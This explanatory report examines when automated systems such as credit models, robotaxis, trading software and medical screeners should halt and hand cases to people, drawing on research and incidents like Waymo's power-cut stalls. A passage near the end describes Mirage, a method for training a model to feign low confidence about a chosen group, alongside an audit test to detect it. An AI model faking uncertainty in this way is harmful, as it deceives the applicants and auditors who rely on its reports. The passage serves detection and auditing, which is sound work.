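Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many of these checks measure the wrong thing, so better tuning will not fix them. They mostly study neural networks that sort images into classes. A network trained to tell cars from trucks does not need to learn how a dog differs from both. If a dog shares the features that the network uses to recognise trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence. The user wants to know whether the picture comes from a different source than the training pictures, but the usual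 checks only measure whether the features the network extracts from it are unusual, or whether the network's choice of label is uncertain.

### Differences the network never learned

Before it assigns a label, a network converts an image into hundreds of numbers. Li and colleagues call these numbers features too. The network learned them because they helped it separate the training classes, whereas the lender chose utilisation and late payments in advance. A feature-based check measures how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images.

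A check for unfamiliar inputs fails if the numbers it uses don't distinguish them from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it pictures of dogs. The network's numbers for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A check based on Mahalanobis distance rated a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time (AUC 0.537).

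They also estimated how well any feature-based check could do. They trained a classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real check would not have the unfamiliar images in advance, so they treated the classifier's remaining errors as unavoidable. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, its error rate was still above 5% for the largest network they tested, which had learned from internet-scale data.

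A feature-based check can also fail because irrelevant numbers obscure the useful ones. Keeping only the most informative combinations of numbers raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar case will appear.

### Confident mistakes and difficult ordinary cases

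Confidence checks have a different weakness, because a network can assign a high probability to a label that makes no sense. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks on three sets of unfamiliar images, using the highest class probability as the measure of confidence. They set each threshold so that the check accepted 95% of familiar images, but on average it also accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

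The results for text were worse. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96% of the time on familiar material. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar cases, the confidence checks accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs based on questions about Wikipedia. Accepting 95% of pairs at random would have worked as well on the captions.

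These checks also stop ordinary cases that are merely hard. Some photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, show several objects, so more than one label is correct. The networks were less confident about these photographs, even though they came from the same collection as the training data. The confidence checks barely separated them from unfamiliar images, with an AUC of about 0.6.

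### Why the usual repairs fall short

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies:

- Combining distance and confidence helped with some networks and images but not consistently.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for things similar to the examples in that class. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often not hamsters and mice.
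- Training a network to be unsure about a large set of odd images improved detection on most tests. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred ones.
- Measuring uncertainty about the model itself, for instance through disagreement among several versions of it, became less useful as the training data grew. With enough data the versions agree, even about cases unlike any they have seen.

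A density check may seem to avoid these problems because it can work without a classifier. Li and colleagues object that it uses only half of the necessary information. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case x came from another source are proportional to

p(x | other source) / p(x | training source)

A density check estimates only the ratio's denominator, which is the density in the training data. In one of their examples, a single feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in the training data and on 2 in the other source. The ratio is then e^(2x − 2). A density check treats cases at x = 2 and x = −2 alike because they have the same density in the training data, but the ratio is about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 1/400 at x = −2.

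This is a strong argument against using density to identify a case's source, but a lender mainly wants to know whether the model's prediction is reliable. The applicant at x = −2 almost certainly comes from the original population, yet few past borrowers resembled them, so stopping the case might still be sensible. Conversely, a scan from another hospital comes from a different source but may be easy to classify. Li and colleagues say that in many such cases people should prefer a model that copes with the change to one that only flags it.

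### Evidence that similarity predicts reliability

*Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) tests whether a simple check can show when a model's uncertainty estimates become less reliable. The models predicted properties of molecules and gave either a probability or a conformal range for each prediction. The check counted a molecule as outside the limits if its average distance from the three most similar molecules in the training data was unusually large. It compared the chemical structures directly, so it did not depend on what the model had learned.

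Hosni and colleagues tested the models on molecules that chemists studied after the training molecules, or on clusters of similar structures kept out of training. The table shows how often the results were worse outside the limits than inside. Each percentage is a share of the properties tested or, for the pesticide company Syngenta, of the time periods. The ranges arise because the team used several measures of performance.

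| Data | Test molecules | Predictions worse outside | Uncertainty estimates worse outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity against 12 biological targets (yes/no) | Later | 67–83% | 25–92% |
| 12 toxicity tests (yes/no) | Later | 25–100% | 67–100% |
| Strength of activity against 21 targets | Separate clusters | 85–100% | 60–95% |
| Syngenta: persistence in soil (yes/no) | Later | 0–75% | 75–100% |
| Syngenta: preference for oil over water | Later | 100% | 50–100% |

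The differences usually went in the expected direction, but many were not statistically significant. None of the differences for the toxicity tests were significant, probably because only 4 to 20 molecules in each test set fell outside the limits.

The conformal ranges should have contained the measured value 68% of the time. In an example for COX-2, an enzyme that some painkillers block, they did so 69% of the time for randomly chosen molecules but 61% for a separate cluster. On Syngenta's oil-and-water data, coverage reached 68% in two of the four periods for molecules inside the limits, but never for those outside. On the 21 public targets, average coverage was slightly below 68% even for molecules inside the limits. The check therefore identified where the ranges were more trustworthy, but it did not reliably restore the guaranteed 68% coverage. Syngenta funded the study, although most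 of the data and all of the code are public.

Schultz and colleagues provide similar evidence for density. They tested four types of model on four sets of materials data and one artificial set, using test cases that were increasingly unlike the training data. They counted a prediction as reliable if its error was smaller than the typical error from always guessing the average. They then measured the share of accepted predictions that were reliable, summarised over many density cut-offs. For individual cases, this score ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, compared with 0.43 to 0.75 for accepting cases at random.

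When they instead grouped cases of similar density and judged each group by its overall error, most scores were 1.00. Grouping removes much of the effect of luck, since a poor model sometimes gets a single case right. But a lender decides one application at a time, so the scores for individual cases are the relevant ones. Those ranged from 0.96 (baseline 0.48) for one model of diffusion in metals to 0.70 (baseline 0.62) for one model of superconductors.

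None of this refutes Li and colleagues. The chemists' models always predicted the same property, so a right answer always existed, whereas a network that can only answer "car" or "truck" cannot be right about a dog. Lending is closer to the chemistry in this respect, because every borrower either repays or defaults.

### Good predictions outside the limits

One objection to strict limits is that they discard cases the model would have got right. For the 12 biological targets, 57% to 96% of the later molecules fell outside the limits that Hosni and colleagues used. A laboratory that ignored every prediction outside those limits would have had little use for the model on new molecules.

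Predictions outside the limits often still contained useful information. For the 21 targets with numerical results, they were positively correlated with the measured values in 92% of the tests, compared with 100% inside. The yes/no models did worse. They beat chance in only 46% of the tests outside the limits, compared with 76% inside, on a measure that gives both classes equal weight. In one of the superconductor tests by Schultz and colleagues, the chosen cut-off accepted only groups that the model predicted well, but it also rejected 39% of such groups.

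Whether to halt should therefore depend on the fallback as well as the model. Suppose the lender's model is right for 95% of familiar applicants and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If loan officers are right about only 75% of the unfamiliar applicants, sending these cases to the officers adds mistakes.

But the lender usually doesn't know the 80%. It also can't rely on the model's probabilities, which tend to be less accurate outside the limits. The lender could find out by having both the model and the officers judge a sample of unfamiliar applicants, lending to some whom either would refuse, and waiting to see whether they repay. Until then, Hosni and colleagues suggest treating predictions outside the limits as maximally uncertain, which is cautious but reasonable when mistakes are expensive.

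### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and changed cases

A single alarm can't tell staff what is wrong, and some problems trigger no alarm at all. These three applicants all have a high risk of a wrong decision:

| Problem | Example | Distance check on the full file | Confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar case | A newcomer with an empty credit file | Probably halts | May pass |
| Ambiguous case | Half of the past borrowers with similar files defaulted | Passes | Halts |
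| Changed answer | An ordinary file from a town whose main employer has just closed | Passes | Passes |

A loan officer can ask the newcomer for information that the model didn't have, such as rent receipts or a credit history from abroad. The ambiguous applicant may have nothing more to provide. The model's estimate of a 50% risk could be accurate, in which case the lender has to decide whether to accept that risk.

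In the town with the closed employer, the files look the same as before, but more borrowers will default. Suppose the default rate for borrowers with a certain kind of file rises from 5% to 15%. The model still gives each of them a 95% chance of repaying. The population stability index doesn't change either, because the mix of files is the same. If the lender makes 200 such loans, it will expect 10 defaults and get about 30, which is far too many to be chance, but it will learn this only after making the loans. It would do better to watch for early missed payments, or have staff suspend the model for that town when they hear about the closure.

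### How many alarms are false

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 applications are outside the limits, and the check catches 95% of these while wrongly stopping 5% of the rest. It catches 95 of the 100 unfamiliar cases and stops 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Of the 590 cases it stops, only 95, or 16%, are truly outside. In general, if a share π of cases is outside, the check catches a share d of them, and it wrongly stops a share f of the others, then

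share of halts that are correct = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The result depends heavily on all three numbers:

| Cases outside | Caught | Familiar cases stopped | Total halts per 10,000 | Truly outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 590 | 95 (16%) |
| 1% | 33.5% | 5% | about 529 | about 34 (6%) |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 194 | 95 (49%) |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 2,300 | 1,900 (83%) |

The second row uses the average detection rate that Li and colleagues found for confidence checks on images. With this check, the lender's staff would review nearly as many cases as in the first row, but the check would miss about 66 of the 100 unfamiliar applicants. The last row might describe a lender that has just started advertising to newcomers.

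Data on past borrowers can be used to estimate f but not d, and a value of d measured on one kind of unfamiliar case may not hold for another. A vendor's claim that its check catches 95% of unfamiliar cases therefore means little unless the vendor says which kinds it tested.

A car has to repeat such checks throughout a trip. If it checked once a second and one check in a thousand gave a false alarm, it would have three or four false alarms an hour. Its designers will want a much less sensitive check, which will also miss more of the situations it should catch.

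### Waymo's cars in a closed construction zone

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Kelety (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the department considered the taxis an "imminent hazard".

Waymo's cars had already had trouble with freeway construction that year, driving past signs for closed ramps and into closed lanes in April and May. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled its software in June, after federal regulators found that the system did not recognise freeway construction zones, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July.

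On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said the incident involved no injuries or collisions. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down. The DMV issued its order on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Chen (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that a further recall followed.

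The regulators found that the software did not recognise construction zones in the spring incidents. Potter and Inquisitr report where the cars went in November, but not whether the software recognised the closure. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect construction zones and that they respond safely, so these conditions do not settle whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and responded wrongly.

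The distinction matters for any automatic halt, because no rule against entering closed lanes could have stopped the cars if the software didn't recognise the closure. In that case, Waymo would need better detection or outside information, such as a live list of closures from the road authority. If the software did recognise the closure, it had the information it needed to stop or turn away, and the fault lay in what it did next. To find out which happened, investigators would need stored sensor data and a record of how the software classified the cones and signs.

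The police incident may have been a harder problem. Software could correctly identify every vehicle and still not detect that the patrol cars were acting as a barrier. Overtaking a slow vehicle is normally fine, so the scene could have resembled ordinary traffic even though the right action had changed.

Waymo's good average safety record also doesn't show whether its cars can tell when they are outside their limits. Potter reports the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles, but an average over so many miles reveals little about rare situations such as closed freeway lanes. It was the DMV and the company that suspended freeway driving, days after the cars had entered the closure.

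## Is stopping safe, and what does it cost?

The argument for halting holds only if stopping is safer than carrying on and someone is free to take over. Neither was true for many of Waymo's cars during a power cut in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also asks an employee to confirm that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, but a surge in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

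Two later filings to the state regulator give more detail. One is from the company, Waymo (2026), and the other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cope for several hours |
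| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car blocking the way to another fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
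| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates how often a car was waiting for an employee. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a hearing in March 2026, reports that over 1,500 cars stalled, but this figure seems to count stops rather than cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

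The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, cars blocked public transport. SFMTA concedes that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut in its records, but it believes the records omit many incidents because staff were too busy to write reports.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was a second fallback, and it was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls without getting an effective response.

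### Why the requests came all at once

On an ordinary day, cars request help for mostly unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked truck or a confusing road sign. In a power cut, hundreds of cars have the same problem within minutes of each other.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The request rates that follow are invented. Suppose each assistant can answer two requests a minute and each car normally sends one an hour. Together, the assistants can answer 140 requests a minute, and the fleet sends 50 on average. If the requests are independent, the fleet will hardly ever send more than 75 in a minute, so the company seems to have plenty of staff.

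Suppose the traffic lights fail in a blackout, and each of 829 cars needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. The rest of the fleet uses 36 of the 140 answers available each minute, which leaves 104 for these cars. They would need about 150 a minute to avoid a queue. With only 104, about 520 are driving at any moment and the other 309 are standing at intersections, for about three minutes per stop.

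If the cars needed an answer half as often, they would send about 79 requests a minute and the queue would disappear. A company can therefore run for months with no sign of trouble and then have hundreds of cars stuck after a moderate rise in demand. Neither tests of single cars nor averages from ordinary days would reveal this.

Stopped cars can also cause further stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each car as independent. Smith also speculates that sorting and assigning requests poorly can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that other experts at first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection.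 Waymo's filing gives the volume of requests as the cause and doesn't mention lost connections.

A lender's loan officers would face a similar queue if a credit bureau fault emptied two-thirds of the files, but the applicants would wait at home rather than in an intersection.

### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, the company apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first.

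Reducing requests is probably more effective than hiring enough staff for the worst day of the year, but it makes the cars rely more on their own software at dark intersections. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and it is now giving up some of that caution because the fleet has grown too large for them.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, rejected the idea that the event was too unusual to plan for, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time."

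Smith's main objection is that a car has not reached a minimal risk condition if it pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not. He says its system should arguably count as Level 3, which depends on a person as the fallback. He has been pressing for a minimum standard for what counts as a safe stop.

San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet. It also wants data on where and for how long cars stop. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot do the calculation above with real numbers.

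California has addressed part of this. The state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules requiring companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report immobilised vehicles. The announcement mentions licensing and training standards for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff.

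In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's plans to expand its service area, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the power cut. The CPUC ruled the protest out of scope in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), partly because the DMV is responsible for determining whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

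Cars have since blocked streets for other reasons. Some ran out of charge over the Fourth of July holiday (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). An alert for dead traffic signals would not have helped in either case, but a limit on how many cars may be waiting for help in one area, whatever the reason they stopped, might have.

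### A fallback that did harm

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side-impact collision. The car began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

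Cruise commissioned a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Those errors led it to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

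After a minor crash, pulling over is often safer than stopping in a live lane. Cruise's software pulled over because it mistook the collision for one in which that would have been reasonable. The company recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). Staying put would have spared the woman much of her injury, but two years later, stationary Waymo cars held up an ambulance. The best fallback depends on the situation, and a system often needs a fallback because it has misunderstood the situation.

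The collision also shows the limits of a good record. Cruise had a 45-second video of the dragging and played it, or tried to, in its meetings with officials the next day. But its staff did not point out the dragging aloud, according to Cruise's summary of the Quinn Emanuel review. The review found no evidence that they meant to deceive anyone.

### A halt that never came

Knight Capital's losses in August 2012 show the cost of having no working halt. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, a technician had failed to copy new trading code to one of eight servers. That server ran code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 and that could no longer detect when it had filled an order. It made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

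Knight's software sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the positions reached several billion dollars.

When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then started running the old code as well. An automatic cut-off tied to the $2 million limit would have stopped the trading almost at once, though the firm would have lost some business that morning. It would also have given the staff time to find the cause before they changed anything.

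### Rejected photographs in eye clinics

When a medical system declines a case, it puts the patient at a disadvantage. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand used the company's software to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The software rejected any photograph that it could not grade reliably, which amounted to 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months.

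Many of the clinics had poor conditions for photography. Only two had a room that staff could darken, and pupils shrink in bright light. Under the original study rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. For some patients that meant a long trip and lost wages. Nurses were frustrated when the software rejected a slightly blurred photograph in which they could see no sign of disease. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would look at the rejected photographs first, which spared some patients the trip.

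Suppose a clinic screens 150 people, the software rejects the photographs of 30, and 10% of those 30 have the disease. Referring them all would send 27 people on unnecessary trips, while referring none would miss three patients who may lose their sight. If the clinic has access to a specialist who can review the 30 photographs remotely, it could avoid most of the unnecessary trips and missed cases.

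Trials tend to report lower rejection rates. In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, the first system of this kind that US regulators authorised, the software gave a result for 96% of the patients whose photographs human experts could grade. About a quarter of the patients needed drops to widen their pupils. This rate counts patients and Google's counts images, so the two are not directly comparable. But the trial suggests that better conditions and a second attempt can prevent many rejections. A hospital choosing a system should ask for the rejection rate in clinics like its own.

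### When one rejection leads to the next

A badly designed check can make halts cluster even without an outside cause such as a power cut. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance. A model uses a window of recent sensor readings to predict how many more cycles a machine will last, and the monitor sends implausible predictions to a person. The monitor's main rule, which comes from physics, is that after one more cycle the remaining life cannot have risen and should not have fallen by more than one cycle.

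The monitor compares each prediction with the last few it accepted. Suppose it accepted a prediction of 100 cycles and allows a gap of 18. One cycle later, the expected value is 99. If the model predicts 70, the gap is 29 and the monitor rejects the prediction. Rejected predictions do not enter the history, so after another cycle the expected value is 98. If the model then predicts 69, the gap is still 29. The monitor can go on rejecting predictions this way for a long time, even if the model has only corrected an earlier overestimate.

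Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a monitor sent windows to a person when nobody had tampered with the data, using simulated data for 100 aircraft engines. They first set the threshold as if every window were a separate case, aiming to send at most 5% of windows. With a history of five predictions, the monitor sent 14.0%, and about a third or more for the worst-affected tenth of the engines. When they instead set the threshold using the complete histories of other engines, so that runs of rejections counted in full, the share fell to 3.4%. With a history of 30 predictions, it was 2.7% under either method.

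If a planner spends half an hour on each rejected case, at a cost of $45 per case, the first threshold would add $6.30 to the average decision and the second would add $1.53. The better method needs more data. The operator must have complete histories from at least 19 machines to set a false-alarm target of 5%, and from at least 99 to set a target of 1%. The target is an average over all machines, so a single machine can still produce many more false alarms.

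A lender could have a similar problem if it updated its applicability limits using only the cases its system had decided. The system would send newcomers to a loan officer, so their cases would never enter the reference data, and later newcomers would still look unfamiliar to the system.

### Counting the reviewers

If people handle the cases that a system passes on, their accuracy and cost are part of the system's performance. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, from the company Scale AI, propose a method for including them. If the system decides a share c of cases and is right in a share a of those, and reviewers are right in a share h of the rest, then

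reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

cost per case = cost of running the system + (1 − c) × cost of a review

The organisation sets a reliability target and looks for the cheapest rule that meets it, such as "send a case to a person if the agent's stated confidence is below 80%". It then freezes the rule and tests it on new cases. The rule passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for reliability reaches the target.

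Chatrath and colleagues tried this with 16 agent systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two systems were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, the first needed review for 39.2% of cases and the second for 29.6%. An agent needs less review when its confidence better predicts which of its answers are wrong. Over 10,000 audits, the second system would need 960 fewer reviews, saving 480 hours of clinicians' time if each review took half an hour.

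Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the reviewers' accuracy, h, without measuring it. They suggest reporting the lowest h at which the system would still pass. They also note that h may vary with the rule, since a stricter rule can leave reviewers with harder cases.

The formula does not account for waiting, so a crisis can make its result out of date. Suppose a lender's system decides 80% of cases and is right in 95% of them, and its loan officers are right in 90% of the rest. Reliability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 94%. If a fault then leaves the system deciding only 40% of cases, the officers have three times as many to decide. If they rush and are right in only 70%, reliability falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 80%, even though the system is still right in 95% of the cases it decides. An organisation should therefore also test its reviewers under the heaviest load it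 expects, and decide in advance which cases can wait.

### Who gets stopped

Abstention normally raises average accuracy, but it can make the results worse for some groups. In 2021, Erik Jones and colleagues showed this on five sets of images and text. Suppose a lender has 1,000 established applicants and 200 newcomers, and its model has learned a shortcut that works badly for newcomers:

| Group | Model is sure | Model is unsure | Accuracy if it decides all | Accuracy if it decides only when sure |
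|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 700, of which 98% right | 300, of which 70% right | 89.6% | 98% |
| Newcomers | 100, of which 40% right | 100, of which 50% right | 45% | 40% |
| Everyone | 800 | 400 | 82.2% | 90.8% |

The lender's overall accuracy rises by more than eight points, but the gap between the groups widens from about 45 points to 58. The newcomers who most need a loan officer are those the model misjudges with high confidence, and the system does not refer them to one.

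Jones and colleagues also found that when a group's confidence scores follow a fairly regular, symmetric pattern, abstaining more often helps if the model was initially right about more than half of the group and hurts if it was right about fewer than half. When they first trained models to have similar accuracy in every group, abstention improved the results for every group. Tongxin Yin and colleagues later proposed choosing the abstentions so that no group's accuracy falls. Both remedies require the developer to know which group each person in the training data belongs to.

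Even if the final decisions are equally accurate for every group, the delays may be unequal. A distance check is designed to stop unfamiliar applicants more often, so newcomers will wait longer than others and may have to supply more documents. The lender can measure this burden by comparing halt rates and waiting times between groups.

### Pretending to be unsure

An operator can also use halts to turn people away indirectly. A lender that does not want customers from a certain district could train its model to report low confidence about them. The system would then send them all to a review that takes months, and most would give up, but the lender could say that it had refused nobody and was only being careful.

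In 2025, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is technically easy. Their training method, Mirage, lowers a model's confidence for a chosen set of people while leaving its predictions largely unchanged. To detect it, they propose that an auditor run the model on reference cases with known outcomes and compare its confidence with its accuracy. If the model's confidence is 55% for people from the district but it is right about 95% of them, its uncertainty is not genuine. The lender can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it used its real model for this test.

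The test works only if the auditor's reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, but the auditor may not know whom the lender is targeting. Poor training can also make a model underconfident by accident, so a gap is a reason to investigate, not proof of intent. The test would miss a lender that left its model alone but understaffed the review team for one district. To catch that, the auditor would need decision records that include the reason for each halt, the time of the final decision and the applicant's district.

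## Do explanations and records help the people who use them?

A halted case goes to a loan officer, a refusal letter goes to an applicant, and a stored record may later go to an auditor. The explanations and records are worth producing only if they help these people make better decisions or get wrong ones changed.

Researchers look for four kinds of benefit, which are easy to confuse: understanding (being able to say what the system did), trust (feeling confident about acting on its output), accuracy (the share of the resulting decisions that are right) and successful challenge (getting a wrong decision changed). An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Experiments have often measured trust and accuracy, and sometimes understanding, but rarely whether people get wrong decisions changed.

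### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, tested attributions on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed a sample of online purchases for which a retailer's model gave uncertain predictions. Half of the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's risk score, and finally also the six features with the largest attributions.

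In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions, with the same three analysts and purchases they had not seen. TreeInterpreter, in the table below, is another attribution method for tree models.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
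|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 9.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 11.6% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 10.0% |
| Data, score and random features | – | – | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | – | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

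In 2021 the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but that gain was not statistically significant. In 2022 the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Explanations then added time but no benefit, and real attributions did no better than random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

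Several design changes may explain the difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the true fraud rate for such purchases, 15%, and suggest that the artificial rate of 50% had disrupted the analysts' expectations. They also let analysts pass suspicious cases to a senior colleague, as in their real job, and added ten minutes to the recorded time for each case passed on.

Finally, they measured money as well as accuracy, because at a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time but catch no fraud. They assumed that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the purchase price and that turning away an honest customer costs 0.8 times the price. By this measure, no condition was significantly better than the score alone.

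The analysts were nevertheless certain of more of their decisions when they had real explanations (27% to 36%) than when they had the score alone (24%). There were only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of these differences.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a larger study from Feedzai, found similar results. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional analysts, and compared eight versions of Shapley values that differed in how they represented absent features. No version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The usual technical tests, including one for faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear, so a lender cannot rely on them to choose the version that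 will help its staff.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI predictions alone. If people's scores on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of 0.9 points. The gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several conditions, such as those with three fraud analysts, so the meta-analysis is largely separate evidence from those experiments.

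### How explanations make wrong outputs more convincing

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate, as *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines it. Average accuracy can hide it. Consider a loan officer who gets yes/no advice from a model that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that explanations make the officer ten points more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong:

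| | Follows right advice | Rejects wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| With explanations | 95% | 50% | 86% |

The officer's accuracy rises by six points, but the officer also catches fewer of the model's mistakes. In general, if the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice both rise by x, and the model is right in a share a of cases, accuracy changes by x(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 50%. A lender that sends only difficult cases to its officers may be close to that point, so an explanation that looks helpful in a test on ordinary applications could be useless or harmful in the cases officers actually see.

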